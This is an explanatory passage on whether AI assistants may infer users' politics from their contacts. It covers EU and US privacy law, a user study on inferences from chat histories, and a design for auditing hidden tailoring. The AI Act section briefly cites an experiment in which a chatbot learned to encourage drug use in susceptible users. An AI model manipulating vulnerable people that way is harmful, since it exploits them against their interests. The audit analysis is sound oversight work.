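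The GDPR's list of sensitive traits includes political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. In case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if they reveal such a trait only indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, including his partner's name, for publication online. The Court held that the name could reveal his sexual orientation, so publishing it would count as processing sensitive data.

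That is an inference from a social neighbour, and the ruling makes it hard for an operator to argue that a guess about a user's politics isn't sensitive just because the user never stated them. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the rule applies even if the information revealed is wrong. It is less clear whether an address book is sensitive before anyone uses it to guess something, but if it is, much other ordinary data would be too.

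Consent is also harder to obtain when the evidence comes from friends. A user could agree to let an assistant guess their politics, but the guess might rely on what their friend Ben told the assistant about his own politics, and the user can't consent for Ben.

The Digital Services Act bans ads based on sensitive traits even if the user consents. But the ban doesn't cover traits outside the GDPR's list of sensitive data, such as introversion or income. It also applies only to online platforms, which store information for users and spread it to the public. A private conversation with an assistant doesn't obviously fit that description.

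The political advertising regulation, which has applied since October 2025, is the most direct obstacle to using friends' data. Anyone targeting a political ad online may use only personal data collected from the person who will see it, and only if that person has explicitly agreed to its use for political ads. This rules out targeting based on what the person's contacts disclosed. The regulation covers messages that someone normally pays for or that form part of a campaign, so an assistant's unpaid answer about a candidate would usually fall outside it. An operator that set up its assistant to campaign for a candidate might still be covered.

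The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, covers an AI assistant's answers only if they meet two conditions. The system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it must materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Choosing the more appealing of two honest arguments for a savings account would hardly qualify. A chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in susceptible users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, would come much closer. The Act separately bans systems that infer people's politics or sexual orientation from biometric data such as their faces, but not systems that infer these traits from contacts or likes.

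### American state law

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so people's rights depend largely on their state. California's privacy law treats an inference as personal information if a company uses it to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or attitudes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people have a right to see such inferences, even those a company made itself. But the right to deletion covers only information the company collected from the person, which may not include a guess based on friends' data.

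California's list of sensitive data includes religion, health and sexual orientation but not political opinions, so a guess about a user's party has less protection there than in Europe. Colorado generally requires consent for inferring sensitive traits, but its list doesn't include political opinions either.

Many states let people opt out of targeted advertising, but their laws typically define it as advertising based on activity across different companies' sites. An operator may therefore be free to use its own records of chats and contacts. Rights to opt out of profiling usually apply to decisions with serious consequences, such as those about loans or housing, and not to how an assistant words an answer.

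### What users find acceptable

Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to judge what a language model could infer from their chat histories. The researchers built a tool that showed participants these inferences and the messages they were based on. Each participant chose six that stood out, and the tool added as many as six more that it rated as especially sensitive. This gave 215 inferences.

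The 18 participants were more curious than distressed. They rated their comfort with the inferences 4.0 out of 5 on average, although 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort averaged only 1.7 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. Some of the discomfort came from errors, but people also objected to some correct inferences that they thought the system didn't need.

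Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the others. They were also less comfortable with the company using inferences about their relationships (3.11) than about their interests (4.17).

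The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, so the figures may not apply to other users. The figures also don't show that people would accept inferences from contacts, because everything in the study came from the participant's own account. Some participants objected when the tool attributed messages to them that were written by someone else who shared the account. Inferences from contacts might also surprise users more, because nothing they had typed would explain them.

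Monteiro and colleagues recommend showing users the evidence for each inference so that they can correct or restrict the inference. This would be awkward when the evidence comes from friends. If an assistant told a user that it had guessed their politics because six of their eight contacts support a party, it would disclose the contacts' politics.

### Detecting hidden tailoring

Auditors can already test how a model responds when told about a user. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Cen and colleagues put the same questions to 12 language models every day for four months, sometimes adding the user's demographics or political affiliation. A measure of text similarity showed that the answers could differ substantially. But Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that this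 measure can't reliably separate a change in tone from a change in the facts.

They address this by having a language model rate how much two answers differ in substance, then using human ratings of a small sample to correct the model's bias. Suppose the model rates 1,000 pairs of answers and finds an average difference of 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 100 pairs that people also rated, the model's average is 0.32 and the human average is 0.22. The model's ratings are about 0.10 too high, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 pairs is 0.20. Emmenegger and colleagues make the correction more precise by learning from similar comparisons how the model's ratings relate to people's.

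In the test of contacts outlined earlier, the two groups of accounts would be identical except for their contacts, and no account could state the user's politics. Researchers would assign the contacts at random and match them on everything but party, including where they lived. Every account would ask the same questions at the same times, and raters would compare the answers without knowing which group they came from. A third group, with the same mix of contacts as one of the first two, would show how much answers vary for reasons other than the contacts' party.

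The researchers would need many accounts. The earlier estimate of nearly 1,600 replies per group assumed that the replies were independent, but an operator may be testing different versions of its assistant on different accounts, which would make replies to the same account more alike. If each account asked 40 questions and the correlation between replies to the same account was only 0.05, the audit would need about 118 accounts in each group.

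A consistent difference would be strong evidence that the contacts had affected the answers. It would not prove that the assistant had inferred anyone's politics, because the assistant might only have picked up topics that the contacts often discussed. To check, the researchers could ask about subjects the contacts had never raised and see whether the answers still leaned towards the contacts' party. Even if they did, the audit wouldn't show that the operator had intended this or that the answers had changed anyone's mind.

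Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because the operator might recognise test accounts, use contacts only after months of activity, or tailor answers on subjects the auditors didn't ask about. Auditors could rule out some of these explanations if the operator let them see what data the assistant retrieved before each answer. They could then also check real users' accounts, with permission, without inventing friends.
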